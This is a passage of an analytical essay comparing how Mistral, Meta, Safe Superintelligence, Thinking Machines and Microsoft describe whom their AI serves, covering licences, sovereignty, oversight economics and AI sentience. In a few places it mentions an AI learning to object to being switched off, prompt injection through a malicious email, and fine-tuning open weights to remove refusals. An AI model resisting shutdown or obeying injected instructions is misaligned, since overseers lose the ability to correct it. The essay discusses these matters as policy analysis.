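| May 2025 | Medium 3 | Closed | Customers could pay to run it themselves |
| December 2025 | Large 3 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
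| March 2026 | Small 4 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| By July 2026 | Medium 3.5 | Open | Modified MIT licence |
| 29 October 2026 | Large 4 | Open | Free, except for selling it as a service |

The 2024 licence was the furthest from "open to all". In *License*, a Hugging Face forum thread, mrfakename asked whether Mistral planned to switch to an open-source licence. Someone replied that it probably did not, quoted the terms, which allowed only testing, research, evaluation and personal use, and advised people to "stay away from these models". Medium 3 was closed, but customers could run it on as few as four of their own chips, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Medium is the new large*. They controlled their data and machines but had no general right to share or change the model.

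Mistral published the weights of Large 4, its most capable model, about three weeks after the first preview. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company had planned to spend that time testing the model with developers, security experts and government authorities. Meta took nine weeks to open Muse Spark 1.2 and has kept its best model closed, so Mistral has the better record on openness.

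KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes the licence as more generous than many had feared, but its one restriction matters for sovereignty. A company that wants to sell access to Large 4 needs a separate licence from Mistral. This will hardly affect a bank with its own data centre, but a small town that can't run a trillion-parameter model has to rent access, and Mistral decides who may sell it.

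Mistral also has less to lose by giving away its best model than a leading lab would. Maier reports that Large 4 ranked tenth of 23 models on one general index of ability, which made it the best open model from the West but put it behind the leading Chinese ones. It does better at coding, scoring 41% on a test of agents that work in a computer's command line, against 40% for China's GLM-5.3. If Mistral had the best model in the world, it would give up much more by publishing the weights, and nobody knows whether its investors would accept that.

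Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 from European, Asian and American investors at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to 24matins' *Face aux géants américains, Mistral AI abat la carte européenne* (2026). If that valuation includes the new money, the new shares amount to about a seventh of the company. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, had bought about 11% a year earlier. Mistral is also planning an AI campus in France as a joint venture with Nvidia, Bpifrance (a French state bank) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment company). Foreign shareholders can influence whether Mistral releases its next model or sells itself to an American company, but they can't switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded.

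Governments are important customers. Luxembourg signed a partnership in June 2025 that involved its prime minister and its defence, digitalisation and research ministries, according to Sacra's investor research piece *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. Thales, a French company that makes weapons and other military equipment, was a launch partner for Mistral Compute. Mistral has also worked with the French military, and its mission page lists defence, between manufacturing and energy, among the industries with hard problems to solve.

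### Build or surrender

Mensch made his fullest case for European models in "Build or surrender", an essay published on 15 October 2026. He argued that Europe had left the internet's platforms to others and that its companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. He thinks AI could be worse, because the internet runs on open protocols that nobody owns, whereas the owner of a closed model can raise its price, restrict its uses or withdraw a version. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his warning of economic dependence "unprecedented in the history of civilizations". That may be an overstatement, given how dependent many colonies were on the countries that ruled them.

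The €260 billion is a weaker argument than it looks, because European companies got something in return. A Belgian brewer that pays an American firm €1 million for software and saves €3 million by using it is better off, and so is Belgium. The spending would be a mistake only if Europe could have made equally good software for less, or if the payments gave the sellers power over the buyers. Mensch's argument about power is better, and the June suspension supports it.

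Other prominent Europeans think the continent should concentrate on using AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing frontier models itself. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, thinks a competitive European frontier lab is unrealistic. KIberblick notes that both sides have a commercial interest. Mensch sells models and wants to raise more capital, while Legora builds its products on models it buys.

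Open models from elsewhere make the choice less stark than Mensch's title suggests. Huxiu reports that one Mistral customer had recently replaced Mistral's models with three Chinese families of open models, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and halved its costs. Because the customer runs them on servers in Europe, Beijing can't switch them off. Mistral evidently sees the appeal, since it announced in August that it would host GLM-5.2 on its own platform.

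Mensch replies that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence". A company that downloads a Chinese model can keep it for ever, but has no say in whether the developer releases another, or on what terms. He is right, and the argument gets stronger with time, because a model that is good today may be obsolete in three years. But it applies equally to Mistral's customers. When KIberblick wrote about his essay, Mistral had announced Large 4 without publishing its weights or naming a licence, and customers could only wait for details.

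Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, argues against another alternative, in which Europe would accept almost any terms to keep its access to American models. She is responding partly to *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario from June 2026 in which Europe falls into ruin after losing the AI race. If Europe's negotiators believed that losing access to the newest American model meant ruin, they would agree to nearly anything. An adequate European model would improve their position even if few people used it, much as a second job offer helps an employee in negotiations even if they intend to stay.

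### American leadership and "everyone"

Cohere, a Canadian developer, also uses its non-American identity to appeal to governments and regulated firms, and it usually runs its models on the customer's own infrastructure, according to Sacra's *Mistral targeting European sovereign AI*. Mistral increasingly wants to supply the data centre as well. Mistral's complete package may be easier to use, but Cohere's approach gives the customer control over more of the system, provided the contract lets the customer keep the model after the relationship ends.

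Reflection AI, which two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, wants open models to be American. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build frontier models that it says will be open and accessible to all. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, has argued that if America doesn't build such models, other countries will set the world's standard. Anyone could use the weights, including people in China, but only one country at a time can set the standard.

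The same combination is harder to defend in Meta's August 2026 essay, because Zuckerberg wants to hold other countries back. He spends most of the essay promising everyone a personal agent. In the section on American leadership, he writes that the leading AI systems must "encode our values, grow our economy, and advance national security". He calls for measures that "slow geopolitical rivals" and wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips, which he says have slowed foreign labs.

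Elsewhere, the essay says that agents should share the user's values, not Meta's. The remark about "our values" can fit with this if the phrase means individual freedom, because an agent that encodes those values will do what its user wants, whether she lives in Ohio or Kenya. A user in Kenya might still question why her agent should grow the American economy.

The export controls conflict more directly with the claim to serve "everyone". China blocks Meta's apps, so its 1.4 billion people can't easily use Meta's agent, and the controls are meant to make their alternatives worse. The controls also affect users outside China. The company that left Mistral for Qwen, GLM and Kimi would have had worse models to choose from if the controls had worked better. Zuckerberg supports the controls, which are meant to leave fewer good Chinese models, but he opposes restricting the use of foreign open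 models because people should have the best ones "wherever they come from".

He could answer that a Chinese lead would threaten freedom everywhere, so slowing China's labs protects even people who lose a useful model. This argument extends the claimed benefit from one nation to all of humanity, and it may be correct. But it depends on the leading country using its power well and sharing the benefits. Governments generally believe they would do so, but European hospitals experienced the effects of depending on an ally's judgment in June.

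### Goods that cross borders

Whether national missions add up to a benefit for humanity depends on what the nations build. Some goods can be shared without loss to existing users. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, and if a Bolivian clinic downloads it to translate leaflets, no French user is worse off. Others benefit a nation only by putting it ahead of a rival. If France and a rival both double the accuracy of their missiles, neither gains a lead.

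Suppose one of ten countries has €10 billion to spend. It can build an open translation model worth €3 billion to each of the ten, or a military system that gives it an advantage worth €12 billion and costs its rival €12 billion.

| Project | Gain to the country that pays | Gain to all ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| Open translation model | −€7 billion | +€20 billion |
| Military lead | +€2 billion | −€10 billion |

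A government that counts only its own gains will choose the military system. If its rival then builds one too, the lead disappears, and together the two countries have spent €20 billion to end up where they started. So national missions can all succeed on their own terms and still leave humanity worse off, as in the example of the ten fishermen.

A bloc has a stronger incentive to build open models than a single nation does. If four of the ten countries split the cost of the translation model, each pays €2.5 billion and gains €3 billion, and the other six get it free. This is a reasonable argument for building open models at the European level, and it is strongest if Europe is content for anyone else to use them.

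The example leaves out that a military lead saves lives on both sides when it deters an invasion, so its value isn't always purely relative. But deterrence depends on the other side believing that the leader won't attack, and rivals seldom believe this about each other.

Mistral's work includes both shareable and relative goods. Open weights are clearly shareable, and so are repairs to the flaws its models find in open-source software used worldwide. Mensch would like European companies to stop sending €260 billion to America. That would mostly be a transfer, making Europe richer and America poorer, apart from any savings that competition brings. Mistral's military work for France mainly gives France an advantage over other countries.

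Every country can be independent at once, though a country that could previously threaten to cut others off loses that leverage. Singapore's ability to run its own model doesn't make France less able to run one, whereas only one country can be two months ahead of all the others. Mistral's central promise is therefore much easier to extend to all of humanity than Zuckerberg's hope for American leadership, even though both are national claims.

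Extending this independence to every country would be affordable only if most countries ran models that others had built. If a frontier model costs €2 billion and 190 countries each train one, they will spend €380 billion on rather similar models.

### Whether more suppliers make the world safer

The argument for having several suppliers resembles the one for many personal AIs that check each other, but part of it is simpler. If each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of cutting a customer off in a given year, and the customer can switch instantly among them, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

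Real suppliers aren't independent, because they buy the same chips. If there is also a 1% chance that a chip problem stops all three, the customer's risk still falls from about 6% with one supplier to about 1% with three. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the chips, so a second source of chips would reduce it far more than a fourth model would.

Having several suppliers also makes it harder for any one company or government to dictate terms. At the conference Gerut covered, Daniela Braga, who runs the data marketplace Defined.ai, said Europe and the Middle East are needed as counterweights so that the United States and China don't control frontier AI between them.

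The opposing argument is that each new competitor makes the race faster and harder to stop. Suppose a slowdown works only if every leading developer agrees, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that all agree is 51% with three developers and 26% with six. The true figures might be better, because a company is more willing to stop if it sees its rivals stopping, but adding developers who must agree won't help. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year, and Mensch's two-year deadline suggests he doesn't want everybody to slow down.

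In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron argues that Europe should stop competing to build the most powerful model and concentrate on using AI well. He thinks fear of domination is misplaced because no superpower could use AI as a weapon, even an economic one, without bringing down the entire world order. This seems too optimistic. Washington cut off foreign access to a valuable model in June without bringing down the world order, and threats can work even when no one carries them out.

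His distinction between the most powerful models and the most useful ones is better because it suggests how Europe could get most of the protection without adding much to the race. A customer that wants insurance against a cut-off needs a model good enough to keep the hospital running, and Large 4 may already be that good. A model in tenth place also puts little pressure on the leading developers to hurry. Europe can stop once its model is adequate if it only wants insurance, but if it wants to lead, it will have to keep improving its models because its competitors will be trying to lead too.

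Even an open model that trails the leaders carries a risk, because anybody can use it, and its weights give extortionists the same independence they give a clinic in Bolivia. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking. But Maier points out that anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and that Mistral has already seen some misuse on its own servers.

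### Whom Mistral's AI obeys

Mistral says it serves everyone, but it describes enterprises and governments, especially European ones, in the most detail. Others can share much of the benefit as long as Mistral keeps publishing the weights of its best models.

The principal is the organisation that runs the model, but the model may affect someone else. France Travail, the French public employment agency, is one of Mistral's customers. If it used a model to decide which jobseekers to call in for an interview, the agency would give the instructions and jobseekers would only be told the result. Sovereign AI protects the agency from the US government, but jobseekers would still need French courts and elections to protect them from the agency.

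That gap matters more in countries without good courts or fair elections. A foreign supplier can refuse to help a government spy on its critics, though it can also refuse for worse reasons. If the government runs its own model, no foreign supplier can refuse it for either reason.

Mistral, along with French and European law, sets the limits on models run on its own servers. It gives a version of Large 4 with fewer restrictions only to partners it has vetted. A customer that runs the open weights itself is still bound by the licence and the law, but it can remove Mistral's built-in limits. Mistral intended this in 2023, when it offered to let developers customise a model's guardrails.

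Mistral has no general answer to what should happen when its customers want incompatible things. Courts and common institutions can settle many such disputes inside the European Union, but nobody can settle them between two hostile states that have both downloaded Large 4. Each state will have a capable model that follows its instructions.

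## Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Microsoft

Unlike Mistral, whose customers decide what its models are for, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has no customers, and its founders have said little about whom their product will serve. Thinking Machines Lab and Microsoft have said much more, but they disagree about who should control AI. Thinking Machines wants people to reshape it for themselves, while Microsoft wants to keep it within limits.

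### A product without a beneficiary

Safe Superintelligence Inc. calls itself a "straight-shot" lab, meaning it intends to build its one product, a safe superintelligence, without first selling weaker systems. It plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", and it says its business model insulates this work from short-term commercial pressure.

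In 2024 Sutskever explained that he meant safe "like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety, according to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* The comparison shows how serious an accident he wants to prevent, but a superintelligence that is safe in this sense could serve almost anyone. A reactor that never melts down can power a children's hospital or a missile factory, and a superintelligence that never escaped control could serve everyone or only its owners.

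### Caring about sentient life

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said companies should aspire to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". This would extend the benefits of AI to animals and to any AIs that have feelings. Musk's hope of spreading consciousness also isn't limited to humans, but Sutskever wants the AI to care about the wellbeing of conscious beings.

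Ilya Sutskever suggests that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about people, because he expects a future AI to be sentient itself. People seem to understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, because that is efficient, and he thinks this is where empathy comes from, including empathy for animals. An AI that understood others in the same way might come to care about them too.

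Humans are a discouraging precedent for relying on an AI's empathy. They feel for animals but kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, and Sutskever grants that one might not call their empathy "big enough". If empathy depends on resemblance, an AI would presumably feel most for other AIs.

Patel objected that most sentient beings would then be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, making this a strange goal for anyone who wants people to stay in control. The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 3,750 kilowatt-hours per person. If a superintelligence shared it equally among eight billion people and a trillion sentient AIs, each would get about 30 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a fridge for about a month. Output would have to grow 126-fold for each person to get as much as they do now.

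An AI could care about everyone without giving everyone an equal share, just as people can love a dog without giving it half of what they own. But the AI would then need some rule for how much each kind of being counts, and Sutskever doesn't offer one.

He accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also thought it would help if somebody could cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, though he wasn't sure how. He warned that people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful AI cared for sentient life single-mindedly. A cap would help by preventing an AI from taking over resources such as the electricity grid and allocating them badly, but it would have to bind every lab. It would also protect people whatever the AI cared about, so it is no reason to prefer sentient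 life to humanity as the beneficiary.

Sutskever doesn't seem to have settled on sentient life either. Later in the interview he said that SSI was striving for a superintelligence that would care for sentient life, care for people or be democratic, or "some combination thereof". These goals can conflict, because a democratic AI would follow the voters, who might well prefer cheaper chicken to better treatment of chickens.

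### Whether to release in steps

When SSI began, Sutskever said it would release nothing before superintelligence. In November 2025, Patel asked him whether that was still the plan, and Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still saw an advantage in staying out of the market, where companies have to make difficult trade-offs to keep up with each other. But he now put more weight on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", because hardly anyone, including most AI researchers, can imagine a very powerful AI from a description. He expected governments and rival companies to take safety much more seriously once they had seen one.

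Patel gave another reason for gradual release. He said aeroplanes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he could think of no technology that became safe mostly through thinking about it beforehand. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release. The first product would be like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that could learn any job but hadn't yet learned one, so it would make mistakes and improve as it worked.

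This answers only part of the objection. People would get practice with the new system while it was still inexperienced, but they would have had none with a weaker system from the same company. If the 15-year-old had a dangerous flaw and learned medicine in a week, people might have little time to notice the flaw. Releasing weaker models first gives people longer to find such flaws, but it gives SSI the competitors and customers it wanted to avoid.

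TIME raised a different objection in 2024. It noted that SSI was at least the third company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders believed they could build superintelligent AI more safely than others, and that the race had accelerated each time. The timing doesn't prove that the new companies caused the acceleration, and a lab that sells nothing probably puts less pressure on its rivals than ChatGPT did. But SSI also promises to advance as fast as possible, and Sutskever predicts that a successful release would show other companies that something different was possible, and that they would then try to work out how.

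### Two years of silence

SSI had released no model, product or paper by 14 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, according to FutureSearch (2026), a company that publishes forecasts. In August, Gavin Baker, one of SSI's investors, had said that a model was about to appear.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). The total includes $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) said that the deal would let SSI increase its computing power about tenfold, and that it had invested after getting rare access to SSI's research. Nvidia is well informed about AI research, but it also has a commercial interest in SSI, which will be running its chips.

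Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. If so, SSI's insulation from commercial pressure depends largely on his willingness to refuse them. He showed some willingness to resist such pressure in 2025, when he refused Meta's offer to buy SSI while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, although his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer "will reveal itself".

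Sutskever is SSI's chief executive and Daniel Levy is its president. SSI's silence means outsiders can't tell whether safety is staying ahead of capabilities, and the company hasn't published a test that would show safety falling behind. Its founding statement says its investors are "aligned" with the goal, but mentions no legal form, public purpose or outside body that could hold them to it.

Sutskever has thought about Meta's alternative, in which every person has an AI that does their bidding. He told Patel that this might be good if it could last, but he worried that the AI would earn money for its owner, argue for the owner's interests in politics and send back a little report, and that the owner would say, "Great, keep it up," without taking part. His own solution, which he said twice that he doesn't like, is for people to become partly AI through brain implants, so that they understand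 whatever the AI understands.

### Training as a way of taking part

Thinking Machines has a less drastic way to keep people involved, by letting them train the AI. Its founding statement promised everyone "the knowledge and tools" to adapt AI to their own needs. Its mission is now "to build AI that extends human will and judgment", according to *The Future Worth Building Is Human*.

Thinking Machines starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that much useful knowledge is local, changes quickly and exists only in the heads of the people doing the work, so no central planner, however clever, can collect it. The company thinks a central AI would have the same problem. It accepts that AI can advance without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and no knowledge is hidden, but thinks most work is different.

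A country vet's receptionist, for example, decides which callers should come in at once. A general model has learned from books that some sheep wormers can kill a collie, but not that one local breeder rings about every minor symptom or that a certain farmer rings only when the animal is nearly dead. The vet could write these facts into a prompt, but the receptionist has probably never put most of what she knows into words.

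*Fine-tuning* can pick up some of it. This means training a finished model a little further on new examples, such as records of 4,000 past calls and what the receptionist decided. For each call, the software compares the model's answer with hers and slightly changes the weights to make her answer more likely. After enough examples, the model tends to decide as she would, even if nobody has written down her rules. It will also copy her bad habits. If she tended to put off callers with unpaid bills, the model would probably learn to do that too.

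Thinking Machines sells a tool called Tinker for this kind of training. In July 2026 it also released its first model, Inkling, with full weights that anyone can download, Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The vet could fine-tune Inkling, keep the result on a computer in the back room and use it for ten years.

Meta's Muse is different because Meta runs it. A Muse user can tell the agent what she wants and let it learn about her, but she can't retrain it, and Meta can change the underlying model overnight. Thinking Machines argues that instructions change only the surface of a model's behaviour, while its "deeper habits remain". It also points out that if a prompt could completely change an agent's values, so could a malicious email the agent read. Values trained into the weights would be much harder for an attacker to change.

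Anyone who wants to fine-tune their own model needs examples to train it on and a way to tell whether the training worked. A firm may have both, but very few households do. Muse's users only have to talk to it. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines doesn't aim to make money from Inkling, and that its revenue comes from selling Tinker to customers such as the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, which uses it to improve AI on financial tasks. The company's founding promise was to everyone, but so far its approach mostly suits organisations. Some of them will use it to compete with each other. If Bridgewater's model finds underpriced shares, for example, part of the fund's gain comes at the expense of the people who sold them.

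(Meta also publishes some open weights, so a firm could fine-tune those instead. The real contrast is between Muse and Tinker, the products each company most wants people to use.)

### The receptionist's job

Thinking Machines says it wants AI that helps an organisation cultivate its people's knowledge, rather than AI that "extracts a snapshot of it" and replaces it. Yet a model fine-tuned on 4,000 of the receptionist's decisions is a snapshot of her knowledge, and her employer, who owns the model, may decide he no longer needs her.

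The company replies that knowledge keeps changing, so the snapshot will go out of date. If a new disease arrives after the breeder retires, somebody has to teach the model again. The company cites Toyota, which brought expert craftsmen back to its production line in 2014 so that it would have people skilled enough to teach the machines.

That is a good reason to keep some people, but perhaps not many. A chain of ten practices might keep one receptionist to correct the shared model and dismiss the other nine. This matters a great deal for the company's argument, because the company warns of something like gradual disempowerment if AI leaves people with little to contribute. Customised AI would prevent this only if most people kept supplying knowledge that employers would pay for, and the example of Toyota's master craftsmen doesn't show that they would.

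### Lions and lambs

The training that teaches a model to handle a vet's calls can also teach one to impersonate a bank. Thinking Machines admits this, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that the useful and harmful sides of technology lie too close together "to separate the lions from the lambs". Its founding statement promised to prevent misuse of its released models "while maximizing users' freedom". The company can refuse a customer on Tinker, but it can't supervise someone who has downloaded Inkling. It is researching ways to make models safer without taking away ownership, a problem that remains unsolved.

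It also argues that concentrating control is dangerous, because a single lab that decides the values of everyone's AI becomes "a locus of power to be captured". It argues instead for AIs raised in different places, "disagreeing, competing, and learning from each other". This is Zuckerberg's balance of power with more varied AIs, and it would do just as little to stop one well-trained model from helping someone start a pandemic.

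Inkling is less independent than this ideal suggests. Thinking Machines complains that labs train each model on its predecessor's output, so the new model inherits the old one's traits. But the company trained Inkling partly on data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, so Inkling may have inherited some of their traits. The vet's model could therefore have traits that developers in Beijing chose and that training on the 4,000 phone calls didn't change.

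Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, according to the encyclopedia article *Thinking Machines Lab*. This legal form places only a modest duty on its directors. By July 2025 the company had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, with Nvidia among the investors. Nvidia also agreed to supply at least one gigawatt of computing systems, according to gentic.news' *Nvidia Bets Big on Thinking Machines Lab with Gigawatt-Scale AI Partnership*. Very few customers could afford that much computing. The rest can adapt a model that Thinking Machines has built, but they will still depend on the company, or on another large developer, for the next model.

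### A superintelligence with limits

Microsoft's AI division wants to restrict what the AI itself can do, whoever owns it. In his founding essay of November 2025, Suleyman defines "humanist superintelligence" as very advanced AI that always works in service of "people and humanity more generally". He calls it "subordinate" and "controllable", and wants it to keep humanity "at the top of the food chain".

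His essay distinguishes alignment, which means making a system care enough about people not to harm them, from containment, which means securing and controlling the system so that people are protected even if alignment fails. He thinks an AI that keeps improving itself would need both forever, and that nobody he has met has a reassuring account of how to guarantee either.

He therefore proposes to build a system with restricted autonomy, so that it couldn't pursue open-ended plans without people. It would also usually specialise in one domain, such as medicine or energy. This is sensible because a system that diagnoses illnesses doesn't need to move money, write software or copy itself to another computer, so its developer can withhold those abilities without losing much of its medical value. Sutskever likewise told Patel that a superintelligence could be both useful and narrow.

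Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a medical system that Microsoft tested on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case challenges. It solved 85% of them, compared with about 20% for the best human doctors, and ordered fewer expensive tests. These cases are unusually difficult, so the gap would presumably be smaller for routine illnesses, but the result shows that a system can be extremely useful without being in charge of anything.

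MAI-DxO is weaker evidence that specialisation makes AI safe. It is a specialised *orchestrator*, software that organises the work of other AI models, but those models are general-purpose language models. If very hard diagnoses need a model that is also good at chemistry, persuasion and programming, Microsoft still has to contain that model, and anyone who steals it can use it for more than medicine.

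Another of Suleyman's three examples is a general-purpose AI companion. He wants everyone to have one that helps them "learn, act, be productive and feel supported", which sounds rather like Muse. One difference is that he says the companion shouldn't be afraid to "push back in your best interests", so it would probably argue with the man who has sworn off gambling and now wants to place a bet. Microsoft would have to decide how hard the companion should push.

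### Selling limits to businesses

Businesses often buy AI to save staff time, and they save the most time when nobody has to check the AI's work. This creates a problem for Microsoft that gets worse as its models improve.

Suppose an insurer uses an AI to decide 1,000 claims a day. Employees paid $40 an hour spend three minutes checking each decision, which costs $2,000 a day. Each wrong decision costs the insurer $500, and the employees catch half of them.

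| AI's error rate | Wrong decisions a day | Saved by checking | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| 0.8% | 8 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.2% | 2 | $500 | $2,000 |

The checks pay for themselves at an error rate of 1%, but at 0.2% the insurer loses $1,500 a day on them and will want to drop them. So the commercial reason for human oversight disappears as the AI gets more capable, which is when Suleyman thinks oversight matters most. The insurer's calculation also leaves out the harm to claimants. Wrongly refusing a widow's claim may cost the insurer nothing if she doesn't appeal.

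Microsoft could insist on the checks anyway, but then the insurer might buy from a company that didn't. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe kinds of superintelligence may be able to "develop faster and operate more freely", and he calls for coordination between companies and governments. Without that coordination, Microsoft's limits will probably last longest in fields like medicine, where customers fear lawsuits and may want a person to sign off on every decision. In other fields, I doubt Microsoft would keep the limits after losing many contracts.

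It is also unclear who will set them. *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants both human control of advanced AI and more control by businesses over the models they use. These aims are compatible if human control means control by the insurer's managers. But the managers are the ones with a reason to remove the checks, so this would protect everyone else much less than Suleyman's essay suggests.

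Microsoft's response to its earlier deal with OpenAI gives some idea of how it regards limits that hold it back. The deal barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. The cap was a commercial term, not a safeguard for human control, so he was justified in welcoming its end. But within weeks of being free to build larger models, Microsoft formed a superintelligence team. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took this as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in a crowded race, although Suleyman's essay rejects "narratives about a race to AGI".

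Microsoft AI is a division of an ordinary publicly traded company and has no charter of its own. Suleyman runs it and reports to Nadella, and shareholders elect the board, which can replace them both. The essay welcomes "accountability and oversight" but doesn't name anyone outside Microsoft who could enforce its promises.

### If the AI can feel

Suleyman writes that "humans matter more than AI" and that superintelligence must put human interests "above everything else". This priority is easy to accept if AI has no feelings. According to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, Suleyman said in September 2026 that "AIs are not conscious" and argued that the way Anthropic trains its Claude models could make AI impossible to control. The next day Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reported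 his fear of a new species that would compete with people.

Suleyman and Sutskever draw nearly opposite conclusions about sentience. Sutskever expects AI to be sentient and hopes that this will make it kinder. Suleyman worries about AI that people treat as conscious, presumably because they would hesitate to switch it off and the AI might learn to object.

Suleyman's view could still change. In November he said he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*). He could consistently hold that a conscious AI deserved some protection but that people mattered more. But a "subordinate" AI that could suffer would have interests of its own, and Microsoft would then have to say how much those interests counted, which is the question Sutskever left open with Patel.

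### How the three answer the four questions

| Question | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Unstated at first; later perhaps all sentient life | Everyone, though mainly organisations so far | Humanity |
| Whose instructions does the AI follow? | Unstated | Those of whoever trains and runs it | The customer's, within limits |
| Who sets its limits? | SSI; Sutskever would like a cap on the most powerful AI | Thinking Machines on Tinker; the owner of a downloaded model elsewhere | Microsoft, though Nadella wants businesses to have more control |
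| What if people want incompatible things? | No answer | Different AIs disagree and compete | No method for conflicts between people; human interests come before AI's |
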